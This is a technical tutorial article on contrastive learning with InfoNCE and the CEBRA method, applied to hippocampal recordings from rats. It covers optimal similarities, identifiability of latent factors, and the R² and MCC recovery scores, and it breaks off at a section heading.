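# Contrastive learning with time and labels: how it shapes the geometry of learned representations

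## Latent factors, embeddings and contrastive training

Contrastive learning trains a neural network by comparing samples of data. The network turns each sample into a short list of numbers, the coordinates of a point in space, and training moves the points of related samples together and those of unrelated samples apart. Researchers have applied the method to images, speech, text and recordings of brain activity. They choose which samples count as related, and this choice shapes how the points are arranged. If related samples are those that lie close in time, share a class label or follow similar stimuli, the arrangement can reflect the hidden causes that produced the data.

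*Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) uses recordings from four rats that ran back and forth on a straight 1.6-metre track with water at each end. Probes in the hippocampus, a brain region with many cells that respond to the animal's location, recorded between 48 and 120 neurons per rat. Counting each neuron's spikes in 25-millisecond windows turns a recording into a series of samples. With a hundred neurons, each sample is a list of a hundred counts, or a point in a hundred dimensions. Distances between these points are a poor guide to position, because neurons fire irregularly and two passes over the same spot can give quite different counts. A more useful space would have perhaps three dimensions, and nearby points in it would correspond to nearby positions.

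The rat's position and running direction are *latent factors*, hidden quantities that helped to produce the observed data. They count as hidden even if a camera above the track recorded them, because neither is an entry in the list of counts. The *encoder* is the network that maps a sample to a point in the new space, and that point is the sample's *embedding*. An unknown process g turns the factors z into the observation x = g(z), and the encoder f computes the embedding f(x). *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) assumes, as most of the theory does, that g never sends two different settings of the factors to the same observation. Otherwise no encoder could always recover z from x.

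An *auxiliary variable* is information recorded alongside each sample, here the rat's tracked position or the clock time. It determines which windows are paired. One window serves as the *anchor*. When the variable is position, the anchor's *positive* is another window in which the rat was at nearly the same place, and the two form a positive pair. The *negative samples* are windows picked at random from the whole recording. Training over many anchors adjusts the encoder so that each anchor's embedding lies closer to its positive's embedding than to those of its negatives.

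Photographs often come without such records, so the usual method for images alters one picture twice, for instance by cropping or recolouring, and treats the two results as a positive pair. Altered versions of other pictures are the negatives. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) treats image alteration, closeness in time and joint occurrence as instances of a rule for drawing related observations. In its theory, that rule does much to determine what the encoder can recover.

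### The InfoNCE loss

The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE. In the form that Schneider and colleagues use for their method, CEBRA, it reads

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\psi(x, y_+) + \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\psi(x, y_i)}\right], \qquad \psi(x,y) = \frac{\varphi(f(x), f(y))}{\tau}.$$

Here x is the anchor, y₊ its positive, and y₁ to yₙ are the n negatives. The function φ measures how similar two embeddings are. Schneider and colleagues mostly scale every embedding to length one and take the dot product, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones; their alternative is the negative squared distance. The constant τ is the *temperature*, and ψ is φ divided by τ. The logarithm is natural, and 𝔼 is the average over many random draws of anchor, positive and negatives. The first term falls as the positive becomes more similar to the anchor, and the second rises as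 any negative becomes more similar to it.

Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and an anchor has similarity 0.9 to its positive and similarities 0.2, −0.5 and 0.8 to three negatives.

| Sample | Similarity φ | ψ = φ/τ | e^ψ | Share of the negatives' sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 1.8 | | |
| Negative 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 22% |
| Negative 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.37 | 5% |
| Negative 3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.95 | 73% |

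The three exponentials add up to 6.81, whose logarithm is 1.92, so the loss is 1.92 − 1.80 = 0.12. An encoder that gave all four samples the same score ψ would have a loss of log 3, about 1.10, for any ψ, since −ψ + log(3e^ψ) = log 3. Shuffling the labels removes their relation to the neural activity, and training can then end at this value (log n in general).

Negative 3 has by far the largest share. The shares in the last column are also the slopes of the loss with respect to the three scores, so a training step pushes on negative 3 more than three times as hard as on negative 1 and about thirteen times as hard as on negative 2. The temperature controls how uneven the shares are. At τ = 0.25, the same similarities would give negative 3 a share of 91%.

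Negative 3 may come from the far end of the track, in which case the encoder has confused two places and pushing the embeddings apart corrects the error. But because negatives are drawn at random from the whole recording, one will sometimes come from a window close to the anchor's own position, and the loss pushes it away just as hard. The embeddings settle where the pull toward positives balances the push away from negatives, and this balance has an exact form.

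van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced InfoNCE as a classification problem: given N samples, of which one is the positive, pick it out. Write p(y|x) for the probability of drawing y as a positive for the anchor x, and p(y) for the probability of drawing it at random. If sample i is the positive, the probability of the whole set is p(yᵢ|x) times the product of p(y) over all the others. Comparing this across the N candidates and dividing top and bottom by the product of every p(y), one finds that sample i is the positive with probability

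$$\frac{p(y_i|x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_j p(y_j|x)/p(y_j)}.$$

The best possible score e^ψ is therefore proportional to p(y|x)/p(y), which is how many times more likely y is as a partner of x than as a random draw. Suppose the rat spends equal time in each of sixteen ten-centimetre stretches of the track, and positives always come from the anchor's own stretch. A window from that stretch then has a ratio of sixteen, and a window from anywhere else has a ratio of zero. The encoder has to reproduce this pattern of pairings as similarities between embeddings, but it doesn't have to model the spike counts themselves.

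This also sets a lower bound on the loss. With many negatives, L − log n cannot go below minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions that positives and negatives are drawn from, which measures how much the two differ. For the sixteen stretches, the divergence is log 16, or 2.77, so the bound is −2.77. A value of zero means that the encoder has found nothing. For the worked anchor, the value is 0.12 − 1.10 = −0.98.

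Van den Oord's original version also includes the positive in the sum. The loss in the worked example then becomes 0.75, which is minus the logarithm of the 47% probability assigned to the positive, and the uninformative value becomes log 4, about 1.39. Zimmermann and colleagues note that their theoretical results hold for both forms. However, raw loss values from the two forms are not comparable, and only the form that sums over negatives alone can drop below zero.

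### Why fitting the data does not fix the layout

Pairs and auxiliary variables are needed because a good fit to the data does not determine how a latent space is laid out. Generative models such as variational autoencoders try to fit the data directly. They assume a distribution for the latent factors, pass samples from it through a *decoder* (a network that turns a point of the latent space back into data), and adjust the decoder until its output has the same distribution as the real data. Many different latent spaces can achieve this equally well.

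The simplest case has two independent Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating them by 45 degrees gives new coordinates, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, that are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. If the decoder first reverses this rotation, it produces the same observations as before. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that the data distribution is therefore unchanged. Collecting more data cannot distinguish the two models, even though each coordinate in the second is a mixture of both original factors.

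Mixing factors within a coordinate matters to anyone who wants to use the coordinates. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without disturbing a knife beside it. If one learned coordinate mixes the two positions, changing it to move the cup also moves the knife, even though the representation as a whole has lost no information and predicts just as well.

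If g is linear, the factors are recoverable as long as at most one of them is Gaussian, a classical result that *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2019) uses as its starting point. If g is nonlinear, even non-Gaussian factors are not recoverable. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) includes a construction that shows why. It transforms each factor into a Gaussian, rotates the pair, and transforms each coordinate back. If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) in Gaussian coordinates. A 45-degree rotation takes it to (0.91, 0.91), and transforming back gives (0.82, 0.82). Had the first factor been 0.1 instead of 0.9, the result would have been (0.18, 0.18), so changing one old factor changes both new ones. The new factors are still uniform and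 independent, and a flexible decoder can generate the same data from them. Any other angle would also work. The angle can even vary with distance from the origin, which leaves the Gaussian density unchanged, and then no linear map recovers the original factors.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved the general result that for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the distribution exactly while making every new factor depend on every old one. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and without access to the true factors, they found no reliable way to pick out the models that separated them well.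 The theorem concerns arbitrary generating processes. Locatello and colleagues note that real ones may have structure that a method can exploit, but knowledge of that structure has to come from something other than the model's fit to the data.

Auxiliary variables can help identify latent factors. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂, are recorded in two segments. In segment A, z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ has variance 1, and in segment B the variances are swapped. After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates have a covariance of +1.5 in A and −1.5 in B. These cancel when the segments are pooled, so the rotated coordinates look uncorrelated, but the covariances can be detected if we know which segment each sample came from. Only the original axes, up to order, sign and scale, keep the factors independent within both segments. Khemakhem and colleagues build their theory on this idea,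 with factors that are independent given an observed variable such as a time index or a class label.

The contrastive version needs no explicit model of the segments. Gresele and colleagues describe training a classifier to tell true pairs of sample and auxiliary variable from pairs in which the auxiliary variable has been swapped for a random one. True pairs differ from the others only in the information their two parts share, which comes through the latent factors. A second recording of the same events, made with a different instrument, can replace the auxiliary variable.

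How much an auxiliary variable helps identify the factors depends on what changes with it. Khemakhem and colleagues show that if the factors are Gaussian and only their means shift between segments, the rotation remains undetermined. Zheng and colleagues start from a representation that is already correct up to a rotation and, without side information, choose the rotation under which the learned coordinates affect the fewest observed variables. Their proof requires, among other things, that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables.

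*Identifiability* is a guarantee that every best solution recovers the true factors up to a stated ambiguity. This ambiguity can range from an arbitrary linear map to just a reordering and rescaling of the individual factors.

### Scoring recovery: R² and MCC

Each of these two standards has a corresponding score. R² is the fraction of the true factors' variance explained by a linear regression on the embedding. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between true factors and embedding coordinates, after they are matched one to one to make the total absolute correlation as large as possible.

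Take two independent Gaussian factors again, say position and speed in standardised units, and four encoders.

| Embedding | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| (−2z₂, z₁): swapped and rescaled | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ((z₁ + z₂)/√2, (z₁ − z₂)/√2): rotated | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| (z₁³, z₂³): separate but bent | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| z₁ alone: speed missing | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The rotated embedding shows the difference most clearly. R² is perfect because a linear regression undoes the rotation, but each coordinate correlates at only 0.71 with either factor. The bent embedding scores below 1 on both metrics, though MCC computed with rank correlations would be 1. In the last row, MCC is perfect because it averages only over matched pairs, which leave out the missing factor.

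Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested such scores on artificial embeddings with known properties and found that each can be misleading. MCC is more fragile than R². When the true factors are strongly correlated, MCC approaches 1 even for embeddings that mix them. For example, the coordinates z₁ + ½z₂ and ½z₁ + z₂ score 0.89 if the factors are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. MCC can also be high for noise when there are few samples. With half as many embedding coordinates as samples, purely random embeddings reached 0.83. R² avoided both errors, but it cannot distinguish separate factors from mixed ones. Joshi and colleagues advise reporting the score of a random encoder alongside that of the real one.

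Computing either score requires the true factors, so most tests of recovery use synthetic data. For the rats, Schneider and colleagues also report an R² from regressing one animal's embedding on another's. This R² measures agreement between animals, and it would be just as high if all four embeddings shared the same distortion.

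## How time and labels decide which samples are pulled together

In CEBRA, the method that Schneider and colleagues applied to the rat recordings, the user chooses two probability distributions. For an anchor x, positive samples y are drawn from p(y|x) and negative samples from q(y|x). The encoder and the loss can stay the same whether the user is interested in position, running direction or only the passage of time. In simple cases, the two distributions constrain the best embedding so tightly that one can work out its shape by hand before training.

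### One training step

For the rats, Schneider and colleagues trained in batches of 512. A single step runs as follows.

1. Draw 512 anchors at random from the recording.
2. For each anchor x, draw one positive y₊ from p(y|x).
3. Draw 512 negatives from q(y|x). In the simplest setting q ignores the anchor and gives every window the same chance, so all the anchors can share one set of negatives.
4. Pass every sample through the encoder. The network for the rats takes in ten consecutive 25-millisecond windows at once and returns a vector of length one.
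5. Compare each anchor with its own positive and with all 512 negatives, and divide the similarities by the temperature.
6. Compute the loss and adjust the encoder's weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

CEBRA's developers recommend at least 10,000 such steps in their usage guide. The loss in step 6 is the InfoNCE formula given earlier. Schneider and colleagues call it generalised because van den Oord and colleagues drew their negatives from the overall data distribution, whereas here q can be any distribution, including one that depends on the anchor. The anchors may also have their own encoder, so one network could take in behaviour while another takes in neural activity.

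Many contrastive methods draw a batch first and then look for pairs inside it. CEBRA instead searches the whole recording for each positive, and Schneider and colleagues report that this produces considerably better embeddings. That is plausible, because a batch of 512 windows may contain none whose position closely matches the anchor's.

### Choosing the positive

Without labels, CEBRA uses the window a fixed interval after the anchor as the positive. For the rats, the interval was ten windows, or 250 milliseconds. A rat running at half a metre per second covers 12.5 centimetres in that time, so the anchor and the positive usually come from neighbouring places even though the algorithm has no access to the rat's position. The developers advise choosing an interval longer than the stretch of data the encoder takes in. With a shorter one, the anchor and the positive would share some spike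 counts, and the encoder could match them by the noise in those counts. The user controls only the interval in this mode, and how far the latent factors move during it depends on the animal.

With a discrete label, such as running direction or trial number, CEBRA uses a simpler rule and picks the positive at random from the windows that share the anchor's label. CEBRA's documentation page *Distributions* describes two ways of drawing the other samples: in proportion to how often each label occurs, or with every label equally likely. Suppose the rat runs rightward in 90% of the windows and leftward in 10%. With natural proportions, a leftward window is ten times as likely to be drawn as the positive for a leftward anchor as it is to be drawn as one of the other samples, but for rightward windows the ratio is only 1.1. Balanced sampling makes the ratio 2 for both directions.

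Continuous labels need some tolerance, because a recording may have no second window at exactly 0.613 metres. CEBRA takes the tolerance from the data. It lists how much the label changed over the chosen interval at every point in the recording, picks one of these changes d at random, adds it to the anchor's label, and looks for the window whose label is closest to the sum. Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025), in *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, write the rule as a choice of the time t′ that minimises

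$$\lVert c_{t'} - (c_t + d)\rVert, \qquad d = c_{s+1} - c_s,$$

where c is the label, t is the anchor's time and s is a random time step. For the rats the change would run over ten windows instead of one. If the anchor is at 0.60 metres and the drawn change is +0.09, the target is 0.69 metres, and the closest window may come from a different lap, many minutes later. Such a pair has little in common apart from the position, so the loss gives the encoder no reason to keep track of how alert the rat was at a given moment.

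The user can also replace the list of observed changes with a Gaussian of chosen width centred on the anchor's label. CEBRA also has a mixed mode for using continuous and discrete labels together. In this mode, it considers only windows with the anchor's discrete label and picks the one with the closest continuous label as the positive.

The continuous rule can go wrong when factors have different scales, because the search uses ordinary Euclidean distance. If position is in metres and speed in centimetres per second, speed will dominate and the search will nearly ignore position. The developers advise bringing the factors to a similar range first. The rule can also go wrong because it applies a change observed in one situation to anchors in any other. Schneider and colleagues discuss a monkey that reaches in eight directions. Changes in hand position during a leftward reach mostly point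 left, but a list pooled across directions would often pair an anchor from that reach with a window in which the hand is further right. They suggest keeping a separate list for each direction or expressing position in polar coordinates.

A milder version of this problem arises for the rats, whose label was a vector of three numbers: the position and two binary entries for the running direction. A label change recorded while a rat was turning around at the end of the track includes a switch of direction. If that change is added to the label of an anchor in mid-track, the positive sample can come from a rat running the other way. The mixed mode prevents this by treating direction as a discrete label.

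### The best possible similarity

The earlier result from van den Oord and colleagues was that the best score e^ψ is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y). Schneider and colleagues prove the general version, for any q, by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. A shorter argument gives the same answer. With many negatives, the sum over them approaches n times an average, and the loss minus log n becomes, for a single anchor,

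$$\log Z(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y|x)}[\psi(x,y)], \qquad Z(x) = \int q(y|x)\,e^{\psi(x,y)}\,dy.$$

Now define r(y|x) = q(y|x)·e^{ψ(x,y)}/Z(x). This is a probability distribution, since it is never negative and integrates to one. It is the distribution of the negatives, reweighted by the encoder's scores. Solving for ψ gives ψ = log(r/q) + log Z. When this is substituted above, log Z cancels and the rest can be rearranged into two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

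$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\log\frac{r}{q}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The encoder affects only the first of these. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when r equals p. The best similarity is therefore

$$\psi^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)} + C(x),$$

and the loss then reaches the lower bound stated earlier, log n minus KL(p‖q), averaged over the anchors.

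The loss leaves C(x) free because it compares only candidates for the same anchor. Adding a constant to all of that anchor's scores raises the positive's score and the log of the sum by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. With a single encoder, however, the similarity measure fixes C(x). An embedding's similarity to itself is 1/τ for vectors of length one, and zero if the measure is the negative squared distance. Setting y = x in the formula therefore gives C(x), and the formula then determines the distances.

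The lowest possible loss differs between labels, which matters when comparing labels by their loss. Schneider and colleagues use the final loss to judge which label best fits the neural data, and for the rats, position together with direction gave the lowest value. But with two equally common directions, the loss can fall at most log 2, or 0.69, below log n. With the sixteen stretches of track from the earlier example, it can fall at most 2.77 below, and with position and direction combined, 3.47. A loss 0.6 below log n would thus be close to perfect for direction but poor for position. When the user has specified both distributions, they can estimate the lowest possible loss numerically and compare the final loss with it. They can't do this in the time-only mode, because they would need to know how the latent factors move.

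### A line whose length depends on the sampling

Suppose that a rat's position u is uniform along the track and that the user draws positives from a Gaussian of standard deviation s around the anchor's position. The negatives come uniformly from the whole track. Suppose also that each window of neural activity reveals the position exactly, and write f(u) for the embedding of a window recorded at u. If the positive is at position v, the log-ratio is −(v − u)²/(2s²) plus terms that do not involve v. With negative squared distance as the similarity, the optimum requires

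$$\frac{\lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert^2}{\tau} = \frac{(u-v)^2}{2s^2} + \text{a term that depends only on } u.$$

At v = u both the distance and the gap are zero, so the leftover term must be zero as well. A gap of Δ = |u − v| on the track therefore becomes a distance of

$$\lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{\tau/2}}{s}.$$

For three positions in order, the distance from the first to the third is the sum of the two shorter distances. In Euclidean space, this is possible only if the middle point lies on the straight segment between the other two. The embedded points therefore lie evenly spaced on a straight line, even if the embedding space has eight or thirty dimensions.

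| Width s | Temperature τ | Distance for a 10 cm gap | Length of the 1.6 m track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1 | 0.71 | 11.3 |
| 5 cm | 1 | 1.41 | 22.6 |
| 10 cm | 0.5 | 0.50 | 8.0 |

Halving s doubles every distance. The neural activity no longer appears in the formula. The line would be evenly spaced even if twice as many neurons responded near the water as in the middle of the track, so even spacing in such an embedding is not evidence that the brain represents the track evenly.

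In a real recording, spike counts determine position only approximately. If each window leaves a Gaussian uncertainty of standard deviation ε, the anchor and the positive each add ε² to the variance. The s in the formula then becomes √(s² + 2ε²), and Δ becomes the gap between the two best estimates of position. With ε at 5 centimetres, reducing s from 10 to 5 centimetres reduces the effective width from 12.2 to 8.7 centimetres, so distances grow by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2. Once s is well below ε, reducing it further therefore has little effect.

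The assumption that position is uniform also matters. Rats stop at the ends of the track to drink, and a window from a place where the rat spends twice the average time is twice as likely to be drawn as a negative. If the positives still follow the same Gaussian, this lowers the best score for such a window by log 2 for every anchor. The best scores would then require the distance from a busy place to a quiet one to differ from the distance back. No single encoder can produce this, so the trained encoder can only approximate those scores. Schneider and colleagues note that an experiment can be designed to ensure uniform coverage. They prove that, with uniform coverage and a matching similarity measure, the embedding recovers the label up to an affine map.

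### A ring from a circular variable

For a variable that wraps around, such as an animal's head direction, the von Mises distribution takes the place of the Gaussian. The probability that a positive for an anchor with heading θ has heading θ′ is then proportional to exp(κ cos(θ′ − θ)). A larger κ means a narrower spread, and when the spread s is small, κ is about 1/s², with s in radians. If the negatives are uniform around the circle, the log-ratio is κ cos(θ′ − θ) plus a constant.

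With embeddings of length one and the dot product as the similarity, the optimum requires f(θ)·f(θ′)/τ = κ cos(θ′ − θ) + C. Setting θ′ = θ gives C = 1/τ − κ, and therefore

$$f(\theta)\cdot f(\theta') = 1 - \kappa\tau\,\bigl(1-\cos(\theta'-\theta)\bigr).$$

When κτ = 1, the right-hand side is simply cos(θ′ − θ). The angle between two embeddings equals the angle between the two headings, so the embeddings form a full circle of radius one. When κτ is below 1, the solution in three dimensions is

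$$f(\theta) = \left(\sqrt{\kappa\tau}\cos\theta,\; \sqrt{\kappa\tau}\sin\theta,\; \sqrt{1-\kappa\tau}\right),$$

a smaller ring on the sphere, like a circle of latitude. At κτ = 0.5 its radius is 0.71. Sharper sampling enlarges the ring just as it stretches the line.

Above κτ = 1 there is no exact solution, because opposite headings would need a dot product below −1. This limit is easy to exceed. Positives spread over about 10 degrees correspond to κ ≈ 33, so the temperature would have to be about 0.03 or less, while CEBRA's default is 1. The representation should still form a closed loop, since each heading has to stay close to its neighbours all the way round, but the loop's proportions will not follow the formula.

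Although the track is straight, a rat's position and direction together form a cycle, because it runs to one end, turns, runs back and turns again. Schneider and colleagues found a loop in the embeddings they trained on these labels.

### Dimensions reserved for time

Position and direction probably don't explain all of the neurons' activity. CEBRA's hybrid mode adds a time-based loss to the label-based loss. For the rats, Schneider and colleagues used a five-dimensional embedding in which both losses shaped the first three dimensions and only the time loss shaped the last two.

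Suppose that over the chosen interval the position changes by Gaussian steps of width s, and that an unrecorded factor h, perhaps the rat's alertness, changes independently by Gaussian steps of width w. For time-based pairs, the log-ratio is

$$-\frac{(\Delta u)^2}{2s^2}-\frac{(\Delta h)^2}{2w^2}+\text{const}.$$

The label loss requires the first three dimensions alone to produce the first term. Squared distances add up across dimensions, so the last two only have to produce the second term, and they end up encoding h. In the 2025 paper, Schneider and colleagues give the general version of this argument, for factors that change independently of one another.

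The position differences within label-based pairs must have the same distribution as the rat's actual movement over the interval. If the user set a Gaussian of 2 centimetres while the rat typically moved 12, the two losses would favour different distances in the same three dimensions. The user can instead give each loss its own dimensions, but the part trained on time alone then has to learn position a second time.

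### Removing a nuisance variable

Four rats ran on the track, and a researcher who wants one map of it will not want four separate copies. Schneider and colleagues remove the animal's identity by drawing both positives and negatives evenly from all the animals, whichever rat the anchor came from. With four rats, a candidate from rat a at position v then has

$$\frac{p(v,a|u)}{q(v,a)} = \frac{\tfrac14\,p(v|u)}{\tfrac14\,q(v)} = \frac{p(v|u)}{q(v)}.$$

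The rat's identity cancels out of the optimal similarities, so an encoder whose similarities depended on it would have a higher loss. At the optimum, windows from two rats at the same place have the same embedding.

If the positives came only from the anchor's own rat while the negatives came from all four, the ratio would be four times as large for the anchor's rat and zero for the others. The encoder could then lower its loss by up to log 4, or 1.39, just by separating the animals.

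Each rat had a different number of recorded neurons, so joint training uses one encoder per rat, all with the same output space. CEBRA computes a target position from the anchor, assigns it to a randomly chosen rat and finds the window in that rat's recording with the closest position. Long sessions count no more than short ones. The labels must have the same form in every session because they are the only link between recordings.

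The cancellation holds only if all the animals covered the track in the same way. If one rat spent most of its time in the left half, the denominator q(v) would be different for that rat, and the ratio would again depend on identity. Sampling animals uniformly does not correct this by itself.

Which variables count as a nuisance depends on the purpose. Schneider and colleagues give the example of the trial number, which someone studying learning across trials would want to keep. Someone building a brain–machine interface that has to work the same way on every trial would remove it. Joint training across animals also removes individual differences between them, so the developers advise against it in CEBRA's usage guide when a later analysis needs those differences.

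### Labels unrelated to the data

If the label is unrelated to the neural activity, CEBRA still finds a positive whose label is close to the anchor's, but the activity in that window is a random draw. The ratio p(y|x)/q(y|x) is then 1 for every pair, and its logarithm is 0.

One can also see directly what this does to the loss. The positive and the N negatives now come from the same distribution, so on average they have the same score, and the loss can be written as

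$$\mathcal{L}_N - \log N = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\psi(x,y_i)}\right) - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi(x,y_i)\right].$$

The logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, with equality only if all the exponents are equal. The loss therefore cannot fall below log N for any encoder, and it reaches log N only if the encoder gives every candidate the same score as the anchor gets with itself. For unit vectors, this means a dot product of 1 between all pairs, so the encoder maps every sample to the same point. Schneider and colleagues prove this collapse in the 2025 paper, in the limit of infinite data, and recommend leaving out labels whose loss stays at log N. For the batches of 512 used on the rats, log N is 6.24.

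In the 2023 experiments, training on shuffled labels spread the embeddings of the rat data over the whole sphere instead of producing a single point. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to the network's random initial weights, which scatter the points before training starts. On a sphere in three dimensions at temperature 1, perfectly even scatter gives a loss of log N + 0.16, close to the log N of a single point. The loss is therefore a better sign than the embedding's appearance that a label is unrelated to the data.

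In the argument, the positive is a fresh random draw, but a real recording has a fixed number of windows, each with a fixed label. Spike counts are so irregular that hardly any two windows are identical, and a large enough network can therefore memorise each window's label. The label is then a function of the data for that recording. A network that had memorised a random assignment of sixteen equally common labels would reach a loss 2.77 below log N, the same as if it had learned a real code for position.

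In *How to test for*, an issue filed with the CEBRA code, the GitHub user jgraving shuffled the neural data from the rat and monkey examples and left the labels as they were. The loss stayed low, he could still decode the labels accurately, and the embeddings closely resembled those from the unshuffled data. He first took this as a flaw in the whole method. After more analysis and discussion, he limited the finding to small data sets, large networks and long training, and noted that the published results came from held-out test data.

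Consistency between runs does not rule out memorisation, because two networks that memorise the same labels will produce matching embeddings. Computing the loss on windows the network has not seen does help. Memorised labels are unrelated to the data in those windows, so the expected loss is at least log N however flexible the network is. The held-out windows should make up whole trials. The encoder takes in ten windows at a time, so a window from the middle of the training data shares spike counts with its neighbours, and memorised labels could leak through that overlap.

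## When the learned space matches the true factors

Even if the loss on held-out windows shows that a label and the neural activity are related, the embedding may bend or mix the factors behind that relation. For the line and the ring, the researcher had measured the factor and chosen how positives spread around it. Proofs of recovery deal with a harder case, in which nobody has measured the factors and the researcher has only a label that influences them, or pairs of samples whose factors are close.

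### Labels that change how the factors are distributed

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved such a result. (ICA, independent component analysis, is the recovery of independent factors from their mixtures.) Their theorem concerns the classifier described earlier, which learns to tell true pairs of a sample x and its auxiliary variable c from shuffled ones. The classifier's score must have the form

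$$r(x,c)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_i\bigl(f_i(x),\,c\bigr),$$

where f_i is the i-th coordinate of the embedding and each ψ_i is a function that a network learns. No term of the sum contains two coordinates at once.

The factors must be independent given c, so that log p(z|c) is a sum of terms q_i(z_i, c), one per factor. Suppose the factors are a rat's position and its alertness, and c is the part of the session. The condition holds if position gives no information about alertness within each part. The two may still be correlated over the whole session, for instance because the rat gets drowsier and also drifts towards one end of the track. The condition fails if the rat is always more alert near the water.

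A label computed from the data usually breaks this condition. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of an observation x₁ = z₁ + z₂ that also serves as the label c. Since z₁ = c − z₂, each factor determines the other once c is known. The label has to contain information that is not already in the sample.

The label must also change the factors' distributions in enough different ways. At any point z, each log density q_i has a slope and a curvature, which makes 2n numbers for n factors, and these numbers depend on c. The theorem requires 2n + 1 values of c, one of which serves as a baseline. Subtracting the baseline's row of 2n numbers from the row for each other value must leave 2n linearly independent rows, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. For a Gaussian factor with mean μ and variance σ², the slope is (μ − z)/σ² and the curvature is −1/σ². Five segments are enough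 for two such factors if the baseline segment has means 0 and variances 1 and the others differ from it as follows.

| Change from the baseline | Slope for z₁ | Slope for z₂ | Curvature for z₁ | Curvature for z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of z₁ becomes 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of z₁ becomes ½ | −z₁ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean of z₂ becomes 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of z₂ becomes ½ | 0 | −z₂ | 0 | −1 |

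The four rows are independent at every point. If only the means changed, the two curvature columns would be all zeros, and no number of segments would give more than two independent rows. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that Gaussian factors are too simple for their theorem even if both mean and variance change, but the table satisfies the condition as they state it. A label with two values, such as running direction, cannot satisfy the condition, because even one factor needs three values, and ten factors need 21.

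If both conditions hold, each coordinate of the best embedding is an invertible function of exactly one true factor. The order of the factors and the shape of each function remain unknown. The embedding (z₁³, z₂³) therefore counts as a complete success here, although its R² was only 0.60 in the earlier comparison of scores.

The proof turns on the missing cross terms in r. With unlimited data and flexible networks, the best score is again a log-density ratio, log p(x|c) − log p(x). Rewriting this in terms of the factors introduces a term for how strongly g stretches space, but the term appears in both densities and cancels. With y = f(x) for the embedding, this leaves

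$$\sum_i \psi_i(y_i,c)=\sum_i q_i(z_i,c)-\log p(z).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to two different coordinates, y_j and y_k, makes the left side zero, because no term contains both. The right side gives one linear equation for each value of c. Its coefficients are the slopes and curvatures at that c. Its unknowns, which do not depend on c, describe how the true factors depend on the embedding: the products (∂z_i/∂y_j)(∂z_i/∂y_k) and the mixed derivatives ∂²z_i/∂y_j∂y_k. Subtracting the baseline equation from the others leaves 2n independent equations in 2n unknowns with zeros on the right, so every unknown is zero. Because the product of derivatives is zero for every pair of different coordinates, each true factor depends on only one coordinate of the embedding.

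A weaker result holds when the label changes only the variances of zero-mean Gaussian factors. In that case n + 1 values of c suffice, but the encoder recovers only the squares z₁², …, z_n², up to an unknown linear map. Linear ICA can then separate the squares, but the signs of the factors are lost. The earlier example with swapped variances needed only two segments because only a rotation was unknown, while here g can be any smooth invertible map.

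Hyvärinen and colleagues tested the method on 65,536 samples, generated from five artificial factors with a random three-layer network as g. It performed about as well as time-contrastive learning, an older method that trains a network to predict which time segment each sample came from. The theorem requires an invertible encoder, but they did not enforce this. They also applied linear ICA, which can undo linear mixing, to the encoder's output. The simulation therefore supports the general claim that the method recovers the factors more than the specific claim that no linear mixing remains.

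Gresele and colleagues replace the label with a second recording of the same events. One recording may be free of noise, but the other needs some, and the noise must act on each factor separately. The distribution of the noisy factors must also vary with the true ones in 2n sufficiently different ways, which is nearly the same requirement as for labels. If both recordings are noisy, the encoder can recover the factors only together with their noise. Gresele and colleagues also found conditions under which this noise can be removed as the number of recordings grows.

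### Recovery with a fixed similarity

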